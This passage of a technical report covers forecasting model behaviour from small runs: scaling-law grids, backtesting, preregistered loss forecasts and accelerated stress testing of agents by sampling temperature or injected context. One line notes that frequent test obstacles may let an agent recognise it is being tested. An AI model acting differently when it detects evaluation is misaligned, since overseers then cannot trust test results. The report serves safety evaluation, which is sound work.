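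More than one rule can also match the data well. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) fitted its data with two different scaling forms, using the number of training examples N as the size. One was an ordinary power law in which the combined variable contains N^(1/ν). A typical fit gave ν = 8.1, so ten times as much data stretches the horizontal axis by only 33%. Such a weak dependence on N is hard to tell apart from a logarithm unless the sizes span many factors of ten.

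### A grid of sizes and durations

A developer who enlarges the network and lengthens training at the same time can't tell which change caused a failed forecast. A grid that varies width and number of training steps independently separates the two effects. Each number in the grid below is the compute for one run relative to the smallest run, assuming fixed depth and batch size, so that compute grows as width squared times steps.

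| Width | 1,000 steps | 4,000 steps | 16,000 steps | 64,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64, held out |
| 512 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256, held out |
| 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024, held out |
| 2,048 | 64, held out | 256, held out | 1,024, held out | 4,096, held out |

The developer fits the forecasting rule to the nine cells in the upper left. The first three cells of the bottom row test extrapolation in size, and the first three cells of the last column test extrapolation in duration. The bottom-right cell tests both together. If the forecasts are accurate in the rest of the row and column but fail in that cell, size and duration interact.

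Such an interaction appears in loss data. *Skaling* (2026) compared the usual formula for loss, which adds the data and size terms, with one that couples them. Both formulas were fitted using only the lower-compute runs in a large published set. On the 112 runs that used the most compute, the coupled formula had an average error of 0.60%, and the additive formula's was 3.9 times as large.

The nine fitted cells use 441 units of compute, about 6% of the whole grid. Running each one ten times with different random seeds would take about as much compute as one run of the corner cell. A behaviour that appears in one training run out of ten would still have a 35% chance of being missed with ten seeds, and a 4% chance with thirty.

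Each duration needs its own run if the learning rate falls to zero by the end, because the first 16,000 steps of a longer run follow a different schedule from a complete 16,000-step run. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which tests language models on forecasting training runs from their first 20%, gives an example with a tiny one-layer network. One forecaster was off by 0.045 on average when given the loss curve and the planned settings, but by 0.58 when given only the curve. The settings included the length of the run and when the learning rate would fall, which the early curve didn't show.

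The small networks also need careful tuning, or the trend will partly reflect how badly each one was tuned. Lourie and colleagues fitted their scaling law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 to 134 million for validation, and tested the result at 268 million. The validation models let a developer compare several formulas and keep the best. A developer who used the largest models for this would no longer have an independent test of the extrapolation.

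Each cell should record more than average loss. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) trained 255 models and tracked differences between groups of texts, such as regional varieties of English, and answers to questions about AI risk. It separates the initial gap from the difference in rate of improvement. Suppose two varieties begin with equal loss, and loss falls as C^(−0.05) on one and C^(−0.04) on the other, where C is computation. After a 1,000-fold increase in C, loss is 7% higher on the second, although both curves have fallen smoothly. For the questions in this report, each cell should also record refusals, consistency over repeated answers, and errors late in long runs.

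### How far past the fit?

The developer can estimate how far it is safe to extrapolate by backtesting, which means forecasting the largest finished run using only smaller ones. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used this method to forecast a 12-billion-parameter model's success rate on a benchmark where models write out their answers. The forecasts were useful when the fit included models that used at least about a hundredth of the target's computation. When all the models used less, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

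The stated uncertainty needs the same check. In a simulation in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, standard 95% intervals, which assume that the formula is right, contained the results at larger scales only 61% of the time. Several fits can describe the small runs almost equally well, so *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) computes an upper bound on the loss at the target size. A developer can do something similar by hand: extrapolate every formula that passed the test on the middle group and record the whole range of predictions.

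*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends looking for a trend in the errors before starting the larger run. If a formula's predictions are 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.6% too low at three successively larger held-out sizes, its error at the target size will probably be larger still, even though every error so far is small.

### Forecasts recorded before the run

The forecast should be recorded in advance and should state the measure, the range, and the result that would count as a failure. Otherwise, anyone who already knows the outcome can find a formula that would have predicted it.

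In Delphi, Marin fitted a scaling law to small models and registered a forecast for the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens. The actual loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. The large run used about 300 times as much computation as the runs used to make the forecast.

*Meta Models* (2026) later examined all seven of Delphi's held-out runs: three seeds at each of two intermediate budgets and one run at the largest. On a varied collection of texts, the Delphi team's forecasts missed the loss by 0.0182 on average. That is under 1% for any loss above 2, but more than the 0.2% error reported for the largest run, so that forecast may have been one of the more accurate ones if both figures use the same texts. A standard scaling-law fit missed by 0.149. A general-purpose model for predicting values in tables did best, with an average error of 0.0093, but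 its error on the largest run was 0.032, over five times its error at either smaller budget. This model also made its predictions after the results were public.

Marin repeated the exercise with a mixture-of-experts model that has 129 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team registered a predicted loss of 2.252 about a month before the run ended, and that the final loss was lower. In a test of an extrapolation, a loss 1% below the forecast is as large an error as a loss 1% above it.

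*Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of particle collisions, then trained five more models, and all five came within 0.66% of the predicted loss. The fit used only the best run in each cell, chosen across learning rates and seeds, so a developer who can do only one large run should expect a loss slightly above the curve.

These successful forecasts were all of loss. Marin also forecasts benchmark scores in the usual two steps, first forecasting loss-like measures and then using a curve to convert them into accuracy. When *Hinted Scaling Laws* tested this method on Delphi with more of the large models held out, the conversion curve still fitted well, but the loss forecasts became inaccurate, so the predicted accuracies were poor. The Delphi models have also had no instruction or safety training, so even a perfect forecast for them would not show whether the method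 can predict how a finished assistant behaves.

### Speeding up time

The longest runs in a grid of experiments may take months. Engineers use accelerated life testing for the same problem in products meant to last decades.

The mildest form of acceleration is to use the product more often. ReliaSoft's *Accelerated Life Testing Data Analysis Reference* gives the example of a washing machine that a household might run for six hours a week. Running it continuously gets through the same use 28 times faster. For an agent, a tester could shorten the uneventful stretches. If real work blocks the agent once every ten hours and the test does so every six minutes, 100 hours of testing contain as many obstacles as 10,000 hours of work. This covers failures that depend on the number of obstacles but misses those that need time to develop, just as running a washing machine continuously misses rust that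 would form between washes. The frequent obstacles may also make it easier for the agent to recognise that it is being tested.

The other form is to raise a stress such as temperature. The Arrhenius model, which ReliaSoft derives by assuming that life is inversely proportional to the rate of a chemical reaction, gives

life = C × e^(B/T),

where T is the absolute temperature in kelvin and C and B are constants. Suppose a part lasts 1,000 hours at 85 °C (358 K) and 307 hours at 105 °C (378 K). Then B is about 8,000, and the part should last e^(8,000 × (1/298 − 1/358)), or about 90, times as long at 25 °C as at 85 °C. That is 90,000 hours, or ten years. If the true B is 10% lower, the factor is only 57.

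A test at a single temperature can't determine B. *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* discusses an extreme version of such a test, in which a few units survive one very high stress and someone claims this demonstrates reliability in normal use.

The calculation also assumes that the same mechanism causes failure at both temperatures. A guide from the standards organisation ASTM calls this assumption crucial to the final estimate. Stress can add a mechanism. Siemens' *some thoughts on accelerated durability testing* gives the example of a faster vibration test that sets off a resonance that would never occur in use. Stress can also hide a mechanism. Suppose the same part has a second weakness with B = 2,000, which would end its life after 10,000 hours at 85 °C. The tester never sees this failure because the first weakness destroys every part at around 1,000 hours. At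 25 °C, the second weakness causes failure after only about 31,000 hours, so the part lasts three and a half years instead of ten.

### What could stress a trained model?

Sampling temperature has the closest mathematical resemblance. A language model chooses each token at random, and this setting controls how often it picks unlikely ones. If a harmful token's raw score is Δ lower than the safe token's, the odds of choosing it are e^(−Δ/T), where T is now the sampling temperature. With Δ = 11.5, the odds are about 1 in 100,000 at T = 1 and 1 in 300 at T = 2. A tester could measure the odds at T = 2 and T = 3, plot their logarithms against 1/T, and extend a straight line through them to T = 1. This works exactly for a single choice between two tokens. Over a long answer, a high temperature also produces garbled text, which is a new mechanism, and the model then generates later tokens from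 that text.

Another candidate is the state of the context. Sinha and colleagues gave a model artificial histories full of errors, which put it in a condition that it might otherwise reach only after many steps. This counts as acceleration only if the artificial errors resemble the model's own and occur at rates that real runs reach. In the experiment in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a tester who used blocks of irrelevant text to imitate a longer run would have found a failure in counting and missed the one in recognition.

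Wortsman and colleagues stressed small models by training them at high learning rates, and the same remedies worked in these models and in large ones. This work comes closest to a successful accelerated test, although it concerns training rather than use. A shared remedy is good evidence for a shared mechanism, so testers of an agent could check whether a change that prevents failures under stress, such as clearing old errors from the context, also prevents them in ordinary long runs.

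That comparison requires some long runs without stress, and the tester should hold them out, as with the corner of the grid. Suppose the stressed tests predict one failure per 200 hours of ordinary running. If 1,000 ordinary hours pass without a failure, the prediction is probably wrong, because at a constant hazard rate it would give only an e^(−5), or 0.7%, chance of no failures. If the ordinary runs fail at the predicted rate but in a different way, the agreement is a coincidence, and the stressed tests have missed the kind of failure that users will encounter.
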